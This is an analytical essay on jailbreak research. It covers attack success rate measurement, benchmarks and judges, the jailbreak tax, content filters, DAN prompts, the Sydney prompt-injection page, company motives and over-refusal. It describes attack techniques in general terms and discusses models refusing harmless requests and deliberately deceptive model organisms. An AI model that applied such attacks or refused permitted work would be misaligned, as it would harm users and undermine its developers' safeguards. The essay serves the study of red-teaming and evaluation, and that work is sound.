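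Researchers have gained some protection since then. According to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a blog post about the proposal, OpenAI extended its protections to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, and Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers disclosed the flaws properly. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard set of legal protections for good-faith testing of AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. The protections apply only at companies that adopt them.

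### Who writes the papers

Many safety papers come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety, as we would expect if people are drawn to research that takes few resources. The AI Safety Research Tracker searched papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a verified link to at least one of them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. Papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth.

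The specialists have also grown, but more slowly. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, was credited with leading the most papers over the whole period (48), followed by the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers if every co-author's affiliation counts. The funder Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than ten.

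The 16% is a minimum, because the search covered only organisations on the list and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. The bigger limitation is that these figures cover safety papers of all kinds. They are consistent with newcomers writing many inexpensive jailbreak papers, but also with newcomers working mostly on interpretability. Sorting the unlinked papers by topic would distinguish the two, and the tracker's public data should make that possible.

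### How a benchmark turns a small gain into a paper

AdvBench gave researchers a shared list of requests but no standard way to use it. Chao and colleagues complained that papers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, that many withheld their prompts or code, and that existing lists contained duplicates and requests no model could fulfil. HarmBench, which another group released in 2024, supplied ready-made attacks, defences and a judge, and covered a wider range of harms, including copyright violations.

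JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 new ones. It also has 100 harmless requests on the same topics, to catch defences that refuse everything. The benchmark fixes the judge, the settings and the models, and has a public ranking of attacks and defences. Submitting the results of a new attack takes three lines of code. Chao and colleagues describe the system as "fast, lightweight, inexpensive" and point out that a researcher can run it entirely through cloud models, without owning a GPU.

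Creating a common test was sensible, because without one nobody could tell whether a new attack was better than an old one or had only been tried on easier requests. Within two months of the test's first release, other researchers were using its requests, saved prompts and judge, and Google's team used it for Gemini 1.5.

The same features make it easier to publish a minor improvement. A researcher can take a known attack, change one part of it, run the standard test and report a higher ASR than earlier methods. Much of the comparison table can be filled with existing results, and a reviewer can see at once that the new method won. The gain may be as small as one more success, which raises the ASR by two percentage points on a list of 50 requests. The MAGIC paper follows this pattern. It modifies GCG and presents a table in which its method beats the others on AdvBench.

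Chao and colleagues suggest that every submission to their ranking include results for Vicuna and Llama-2, so that readers can compare new attacks with earlier ones. This is good scientific practice, but it also gives researchers a reason to keep attacking two models from 2023.

Rankings and the growth in jailbreak papers probably encouraged each other, though none of this proves that rankings caused the growth. Popular subjects attract benchmarks, and by early 2024 there were already enough jailbreak papers for people to want a standard, so the growth could instead have led to the rankings.

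### How much does cost explain?

If jailbreak research were popular because it is unusually cheap, it should use less computing than other language model research. Hao and colleagues found that security papers, a category that includes adversarial robustness along with privacy and threat detection, had a lower median number of GPUs than papers on other topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only papers on training models from scratch clearly used more GPUs than the rest.

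This is a weak test because only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, the security category is broader than jailbreaks, and a GPU count leaves out money spent on APIs. Still, it suggests that a typical jailbreak paper is about as cheap as a typical paper on language models. Most academics use the GPUs they have, which seems to be about four, whatever their subject.

Cost can't explain why some researchers with little money choose jailbreaks over interpretability, because interpretability can be cheap too. It also had more papers than red-teaming in both conference counts. Delaney and colleagues think it suits universities because it does not require the largest models and leads easily to publications. In *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, David Bau, who studies the inner workings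 of models, describes a laboratory where each researcher tries out new methods on roughly one GPU. Larger experiments there need shared university machines or outside clusters.

Misalignment is the opposite kind of counterexample, because some of the work is affordable but few people publish it. Researchers can deliberately train a small open-weight model to deceive or misbehave, then test whether safety methods detect or correct the problem. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70–80% of academics already used their GPUs for jobs such as running models, training small ones or adjusting existing ones, so many of them have the hardware. But only five of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers are mainly about model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues found one among the 80 company papers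 they examined.

Cost therefore best explains which subjects outside researchers avoid. It accounts for the shortage of academic work on full-scale training, company logs and unreleased models, and it helps explain how so many people could enter the field so fast. Something else must guide a small laboratory's choice among the subjects it can afford. One candidate is convenience. A jailbreak researcher starts with a list of harmful requests, a judge to score the answers and a table of rival methods' results, while someone who builds a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) may have to invent the test as well as the model. Another candidate is that jailbreak results are more convincing, because anyone can see that a safeguard failed when a commercial chatbot answers a request it was supposed to refuse. With model organisms, by contrast, a sceptic can object that a small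 model trained to lie tells us little about whether a large one would lie unprompted.

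## What does an attack success rate measure, and what does it hide?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many tries they allowed, what judged the answers and how strict the judge was. Papers differ on all four, and changing one of them can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Even when researchers measure ASR well, they usually test the model without the filters that a commercial product has.

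### The formula

Researchers take a list of n harmful requests and give the attack up to K tries at each. For every answer, the judge J returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The usual formula is:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₖ J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ)

Here qᵢ is a request and yᵢₖ is the model's answer to it on try k. The maximum is 1 if the judge accepts any of the K answers, so the ASR is a share of requests, not of tries. Suppose an attack gets 50 tries at each of 100 requests, and the judge accepts exactly one answer for 60 of the requests and none for the other 40. The ASR is 60%, although only 60 of the 5,000 tries (1.2%) worked.

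Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading for this reason. They argue that many comparisons of ASRs, both within and between papers, don't support the conclusions researchers draw. For a fair comparison, both figures must accurately estimate the same quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which wouldn't be good evidence for the new drug however large the trial was.

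### The requests

Some lists contain requests that are repetitive or not clearly harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench. An attack that happens to work on those 24 requests therefore gains almost five percentage points in its success rate.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 questions that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities, might break it for seven, and would not for two. A high attack success rate on such questions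 is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

Most lists of test requests are also short. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58% (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). With 50 requests, the margin is about 14 points either way, so a new attack that beats an old one by a single request may well be no better.

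### The effect of retries

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, the expected attack success rate is 2% if the researchers allow one try and about 64% if they allow 50, because all 50 tries fail only 36% of the time (0.98^50).

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
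| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that varies the settings a model uses to choose its next word. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% on a version of Llama-2, compared with 31% for GCG, an automated search for gibberish strings. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives an ASR of 98%. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it generates on the way to its final one.

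Repeating a question can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions 50 times, unaltered, with a setting that made the answers unusually random. They got at least one apparent success on 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different judges and some of the questions were harmless. Still, anyone who reports an ASR over many tries should show that the attack beats asking the same question again.

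The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Imagine two models that each give a harmful answer on 2% of single tries. The first has a 2% chance of doing so on every request, while the second always does so on 2% of the requests and never on the rest. After 50 tries per request, the ASR is 64% for the first model and still 2% for the second. A single-try ASR therefore isn't enough to predict how often a persistent user will succeed.

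The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests. An attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and one that wraps the request in a story scored 32% with a single answer. When both had up to five answers, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The rewording attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain all of the reversal.

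It is fair to allow many tries, since a real attacker can also ask again. Beyer and colleagues note that a company might spot someone sending lots of similar messages, so an attack that needs hundreds of messages poses a different problem from one that needs a single message. Researchers should report how the ASR rises with the number of tries, but many give only one figure.

### The judge

Measuring an attack success rate also requires deciding what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major venues in AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. Of these, 66 used attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model used as a judge. In fourteen papers, at least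 one of the judges was a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer containing none of those phrases as a success.

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with all 520 AdvBench requests, and gave the resulting 1,040 answers to each of eight judges of the kinds used in the papers. The lowest ASR was 1.9%, from the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, and the highest was 7.7%, from OpenAI's moderation tool. Both were for Llama-3.

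These two judges differed on which model was weaker. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama-2 a higher ASR than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's tool gave Llama-3 the higher ASR (7.7% against 3.5%). One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found little difference between the models, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

The hand labels help explain the disagreement. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the researcher had not counted as successes, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Llama-3 looked weaker under OpenAI's tool largely because its refusals mentioned weapons.

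The ASR also depended on the cutoff for success. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

This experiment has several limits. The other six judges put the two models within one point of each other, and the gap found by HarmBench's classifier was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. One annotator did all the hand labeling, wrote the criterion after a trial round, and could not always check whether a claim was true. The test covered two small models and one list of English requests, and four of the eight judges used GPT-4o. The review left out preprints and may have missed jailbreak papers that don't use the term "red teaming", so its counts describe only those 76 papers.

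Some attacks differed so much that the choice of judge didn't change their ranking. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that alters a model's internals to suppress refusals, and all eight judges scored it at least 58 points above GCG. But its ASR on Llama-3 still ranged from 66% to 97%, depending on the judge.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the rate

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. If the judge correctly accepts a share T of those and wrongly accepts a share F of the rest, the expected ASR with one try per request is:

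T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For one model, T is 90% and F is 30%, so its ASR is 60%. For the other, T is 76% and F is 16%, so its ASR is 46%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

False positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR) most when real successes are rare. If 5% of answers are harmful and the judge correctly classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless answers, the expected ASR is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Judges that were accurate enough for the easily broken models of 2023 may therefore be too inaccurate for models that seldom fail.

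Retries make this worse, because each extra answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as successful attacks, independently each time, 50 tries per request will produce an ASR of about 64% for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand for false positives, especially when an attack makes many tries.

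### Answers that help nobody

A model can fail to refuse and still give the attacker nothing useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% attack success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper showed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues read the full answers from their own run and found them mostly vague or incoherent, with nothing an attacker could act on.

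Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested an attack that translates requests into four less common languages on three small models. The attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Changing the judge moved it from first to last among eight attacks. They also read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

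StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, has 313 requests and a judge designed to penalise such answers. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is:

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores 0.5, because those ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.75 and the score is their average.

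To check the judge, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to give higher scores to jailbreaks that the raters found less effective.

They then used their judge to test 37 jailbreaks. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But when they took the highest score for each request across all 37, the average rose to 0.95. Most of the individual attacks were much weaker than their papers had suggested, yet someone willing to try them all could still get detailed answers to nearly every request.

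### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. To separate the model's ability to answer from its willingness, they applied jailbreaks to requests given to a model without refusal training, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

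The StrongREJECT judge rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in maths or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with the original models'. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy lost after jailbreaking. If a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The tax is calculated only from questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

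The tax ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to 92% for one that rewrites the request. Attacks of that kind had some of the highest taxes, possibly in part because rewriting changes the question itself. The tax had no clear relationship with how often an attack got an answer. On maths questions reworded to sound dangerous, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

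Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger models did not lose less capability when jailbroken. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models do lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Losses were generally larger on questions that required more reasoning than on those that mainly required recall.

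Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's family of models, and they used harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. They also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, so a less careful user could lose more performance. In an early test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Even so, the result weakens one reason for dismissing jailbreaks. In 2024, a sceptic could fairly suspect that many non-refusals were useless, but a capable model that stops refusing is now more likely to give a good answer.

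### What happens when filters are added

A typical jailbreak experiment sends the attack straight to the model, without the input and output filters that companies often add. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attacks on seven models with six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and the filter flagged neither the message nor the answer.

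Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter caught nearly every attack they tested. When they used OpenAI's o3, a general model, as a filter, it missed at most 4% of attempts by any attack on GPT-4o. They concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

However, catching an attack with at least one of six filters is an easy standard, because a company has to choose its filter before it sees the attack. PromptGuard, one of the filters that caught the most attacks, also flagged every harmless request in the test, so it was unusable as it stood. The o3 filter flagged 14% of the harmless requests. The harmless requests were deliberately borderline, such as one for a history of bomb technology, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms.

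LlamaGuard, which Meta trained for this purpose, had a better balance on requests without a jailbreak, catching 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless ones. Against the attacks on GPT-4o, though, it missed between 3% and 48% of attempts, depending on the attack. GPT-4o refused some of the missed attempts, so these miss rates are not attack success rates.

The other caveat is that most of the attacks were designed to defeat refusal training, not to get past filters, and an attacker who knew about a filter would try to evade that too. The results therefore show that a high ASR on an unprotected model is a poor guide to the risk from a protected one, but they can't show how well the filters that companies deploy would resist a determined attacker. Chu and colleagues also found that adding defences easily stopped some attacks with high ASRs.

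### Have better benchmarks fixed the problem?

Researchers in this field have exposed most of these problems themselves and have worked to fix them. Beyer and colleagues, who criticize current practice, acknowledge that definitions of success have become stricter and more precise. They also present arguments for accepting imperfect measures: small lists let academics test ideas cheaply, no rule will settle every ambiguous answer, and image generation advanced quickly despite flawed standard measures.

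Better judges have corrected the worst errors. In tests by Souly and colleagues, both HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT judge came within about 0.02 of the human average, much closer than phrase matching did. A researcher who uses either is unlikely to mistake a translated request for a successful attack. Benchmarks such as JailbreakBench also standardize the requests and the judge, which removes two common reasons ASRs differ.

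The improved judges still disagree. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes found by the human annotator. A judge's mistakes can cancel out across a whole dataset, making its average error close to zero, without canceling out for one attack or one type of request.

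Technical details that papers often don't report also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable combinations of settings and got ASRs from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, lowered the rate to 47%. Shared code could standardise these choices, but many researchers write their own because they find the common toolkits rigid or unreliable.

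These weaknesses matter less if the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism, since one example is enough to prove it. Someone does need to read the answer and confirm that it is harmful. The criticism applies most to papers whose main result is a slightly higher ASR than the previous attack's, because a few more tries or a more lenient judge could produce the same gain.

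## Did fear of embarrassment shape early chatbot defences?

Researchers often test chatbots with requests that break AI companies' own rules. If the companies wrote those rules partly to avoid bad publicity, jailbreak research may reflect that concern too. Reputation mattered to at least one company, OpenAI, which lists it among its goals. But companies also tested their models for dangerous uses such as weapons, and a refusal that prevents harm usually prevents embarrassment too, so it is hard to tell how much each motive counted.

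### Tay, Sydney and DAN

Companies had reason to fear embarrassment long before ChatGPT. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. Tay came before refusal training, so nobody jailbroke it in the sense used here. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Tay came out on a Wednesday and that by Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had publicly apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

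Microsoft had a similar problem in early 2023 with the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, which had an unruly persona called Sydney. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed this in a May 2023 talk included in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his blog. He said that Microsoft had been trying to suppress Sydney, and that someone had just published a web page that brought the persona back. Bing's chatbot could read whatever page a user had open in Microsoft's browser, and this page contained disguised instructions to become Sydney again. That made it a prompt injection, but people visited the page to talk to Sydney, so for them it worked like a jailbreak that someone else had written.

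Meanwhile, ChatGPT users were sharing DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who supposedly has no rules. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord a month later. A forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. The basic DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models.

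Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 families of similarly worded prompts, which they called "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and an average of two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days. For the larger families, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. Most accounts (632 of 803) shared a jailbreak only once.

The study doesn't show what most of these people wanted, because it collected the jailbreaks they shared, not the requests they then made. Some seem to have wanted entertainment or shock value. One family of prompts demanded profanity in every sentence, and many jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts for role-playing games. But some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one family took more than 100 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and websites. People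 who only wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have had less reason for secrecy.

OpenAI responded quickly to jailbreaks. According to an article that Willison quoted in March 2023, the company had already updated ChatGPT several times since its release in November 2022. Its researchers were using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. When Shen and colleagues tested the version released in November 2023, 71% of their prompts had a success rate below 10%. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. OpenAI evidently thought jailbreaks were worth fighting, but that could have been because they were dangerous, embarrassing, or both.

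### The screenshot argument

In a post of 5 March 2024, Willison wrote that the most common risk from jailbreaking is "screenshot attacks", in which someone tricks a model into producing something embarrassing and publishes a picture of it. In the worst case, he wrote, a model might help someone commit a crime that they could not have managed alone. He did not think he had heard of a real example, and he pointed out that determined criminals already have plenty of other sources. In a December 2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, he had similarly said that such a screenshot would embarrass OpenAI but do limited damage.

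Willison mainly wanted to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. He considered prompt injection far more serious because nobody can take back private data once an AI assistant has sent it to a stranger. He warned that a company might buy a filter trained on known jailbreaks and wrongly assume it also stops prompt injection. Such a filter could block an elaborate request for a weapon recipe but let through a plain instruction to forward sales figures.

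This is an informed opinion from someone who had spent 18 months warning about prompt injection, but it isn't based on a count of incidents. The point about other sources is a good reply to worries about a chatbot that repeats a recipe from the internet, but it is weaker when a model can do skilled work that its user can't.

Willison did not think that chatbots without tools were harmless either. When someone at the 2023 talk asked where to draw the line, he mentioned a man in Belgium who had recently killed himself after talking to a chatbot. He added that the idea of a web page turning Bing's chatbot into "an evil psychotherapist" was no joke.

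By 2026, a jailbreak could also do a company much more harm than a bad headline. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said it understood that the government was reacting to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, said Fable had refused to review some insecure code for security issues but had agreed to fix it. After further manual steps, the testers had scripts that tested the fixes. She thought the model was working as intended, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws.

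If they are right, the jailbreak itself did little or no harm, and nearly all the damage came from the government's reaction. Companies therefore have a practical reason to care how officials see a jailbreak, even one the companies think is harmless.

### From company rules to benchmarks

The most direct evidence that reputation influenced model behaviour comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI listed three objectives: to assist developers and users, to benefit humanity, and to "reflect well on OpenAI". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), is more explicit and includes the goal of maintaining the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from "legal and reputational harm". In a March 2026 post, OpenAI still listed maintaining this licence as one of three goals.

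This admission is believable because companies have little to gain from inventing an unflattering motive. But the first version came out about 18 months after ChatGPT, so we can't use it to establish what the company was thinking when it trained the original model. The 2025 version also lists reputation alongside the goal of preventing serious harm, and we can't tell from a list of goals which one led to a particular refusal.

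In their 2024 study of AI companies, Delaney and colleagues explain how concern for reputation could affect research. Training a model on feedback from people or another AI system makes it less likely to offend users and damage the company's reputation. Other methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, aim to help people supervise future systems. These were too undeveloped to help with existing products, so they offered a smaller reputational benefit. A company that worried mainly about its image would therefore tend to favour work on its current chatbot. However, Delaney and colleagues were reasoning from incentives and did not report how any company made its decisions. They also counted as reputational damage any involvement in large-scale accidents or misuse, which are far more serious than a rude answer.

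Legal risk may also have shaped some refusals. In January 2025, a security researcher obtained the standing instructions for Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. The sentence requiring it to refuse tasks related to weapons and gambling also covered song lyrics. Willison guessed that OpenAI was worried about lawsuits from the music industry. That is only a guess, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for refusing such tasks.

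Researchers could pass these priorities on by building tests from company rules, as Shen and colleagues openly did. They used 13 restricted areas from OpenAI's usage policy to define harm, and asked GPT-4, also made by OpenAI, to write 30 questions in each area that the policy would stop it from answering. They checked by hand that the questions were relevant.

The areas included malware and physical harm, but also legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. A company has good reasons to stop its chatbot from giving legal opinions, since bad advice could bring complaints or lawsuits. But giving a legal opinion is not comparable to writing malware, even though both count equally towards an attack success rate.

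Many of these rules did not match what the models had learned to refuse. Without any jailbreak, five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of the questions on average. Sometimes a jailbreak made a model less likely to help. GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but refused when the same request was in a role-play prompt, because campaign emails did not suit the character it was playing.

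Using company rules is defensible because researchers can't tell whether a jailbreak worked unless they know what the developer wanted the model to refuse. But it is a mistake to treat every broken rule as equally dangerous. Some test requests may also not have come from company policies. Those in AdvBench, for example, may instead reflect what Zou and colleagues considered harmful.

### Evidence of other motives

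If companies had cared only about embarrassment, they would have had little reason to study dangers that are hard to recognise in a screenshot. A detailed answer to a specialised laboratory question might be dangerous, but most people who saw it online could not tell whether it was alarming or even correct.

Companies did study such dangers, and some of this work is as old as the jailbreak literature. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, covered testing related to weapons and cyberattacks. Since February 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks. According to an Anthropic system card quoted by Willison, the agency gives the company only high-level results, which the company does not publish. The partnership may be good publicity, but unpublished results do little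 to impress the public. Nine of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues examined were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies later built filters specifically against weapons misuse.

Developers may still have been concerned about their reputations, since a company whose chatbot helped someone build a weapon would face much worse publicity than Microsoft did over Tay. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb protects both the public and the company, so the refusal doesn't show which of them its developer had in mind.

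Requests that risk only embarrassment or only dangerous misuse are more informative. A racist poem is embarrassing but rarely gives anyone a dangerous ability, while a dull technical answer may give someone that ability without embarrassing the company. Companies tried to prevent both, so fear of embarrassment was probably part of the explanation but not all of it. Working out how much it mattered would require internal records, such as who asked for each category of refusal, how much the company spent on it, and which failures were serious enough to delay a release. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis for a similar reason. The founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it is unclear how that affects the choice of research projects, especially as the financial stakes grow.

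### From refusing topics to judging answers

Models also draw complaints when they decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal. Willison's example is someone who asks how to "kill" a web server's processes, which only means stopping them. In the RedMonk interview, he also described people who were angry that a model wouldn't write a racist poem to illustrate a lecture on why such poems are bad. By 2024, benchmarks such as JailbreakBench were testing for over-refusal.

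OpenAI loosened its rules on sensitive topics in February 2025. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the new version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Models could now discuss controversial subjects as long as they did not help anyone do harm. OpenAI still listed its licence to operate among its goals when it announced the change, so it relaxed the rules while still caring about its reputation.

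The larger change came with GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI began training models to make the answer safe instead of deciding whether to refuse the request. Yuan and colleagues accepted that refusals work well against openly malicious requests. But they found that refusals break down easily when a user hides the purpose of a request, and that they are poorly suited to subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful than o3, which it had trained to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the results suggest that many of the old refusals had done little for safety.

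Fear of bad publicity could explain both the strict refusals of 2023 and the looser rules that followed, so it is a weak explanation of either. Banning a whole topic protects a company from headlines about that topic, but people also mock chatbots that lecture them, and customers can switch to a competitor. The changes are therefore weak evidence of a move from avoiding embarrassment to preventing harm, even though judging the answer focuses on whether it would help someone do damage. The simplest reason for the later change may be that OpenAI wanted a more useful product and had found a way to make one without making it less safe.

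The change also affects what jailbreak tests measure, which was part of Evtimov's complaint in July 2025. A judge that only checks for refusals will count a safe, general answer as a successful attack. Similarly, a researcher who uses a list of requests based on a 2023 usage policy may be testing whether models obey rules that their developers have since relaxed.

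## Have new jailbreak papers stopped teaching us anything?

Papers that only slightly improve a known kind of jailbreak have taught researchers little. Researchers were still learning in 2026 from papers that explained why jailbreaks work or broke defences that people trusted. The two kinds of paper can be hard to tell apart because both usually report an attack success rate.

### The case against incremental papers

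In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published in April 2025 in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, security researcher Javier Rando treats refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a way to test it. On this view, the first jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that refusal training could fail when someone reworded a request. GCG and the attacks that use another language model to write prompts were also valuable because they were new ways to attack models at scale.

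Rando thinks that most papers since then have added little. He says researchers should ask before starting a project whether they will find a new vulnerability, which would help people understand how a model's security fails, or only a better way to exploit an old one. He calls the second kind of work "not very interesting academically". A typical example takes a method that already works on some model, changes it slightly and reports a success rate 5% higher. Many of these papers invent another fictional scenario for a role-play jailbreak.

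The post compares this to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that research teams used for years in a contest to build the most accurate image classifier. This is slightly unfair to ImageNet, since the 2012 winner persuaded much of the field to take up deep neural networks. Competing for a higher score can produce an important idea if finding one is the easiest way to raise the score, but jailbreak researchers may find it easier to allow more tries or use a more lenient judge.

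*Do not write that jailbreak paper* also draws on the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The extra data overwrites the memory next to it, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the program. A 1996 article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", made the technique famous. As Rando tells it, the papers that mattered after that introduced different ways to exploit the flaw, such as using the program's existing code for the attack, or ways to stop it, such as putting the program's contents in unpredictable places in memory. Rando says academics did not write hundreds of papers on more overflows of the same kind.

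People kept finding individual buffer overflows, and software companies needed to know about them, but people mostly recorded them in bug reports and databases. Researchers could treat jailbreaks the same way, reporting a new one to the company without writing a conference paper.

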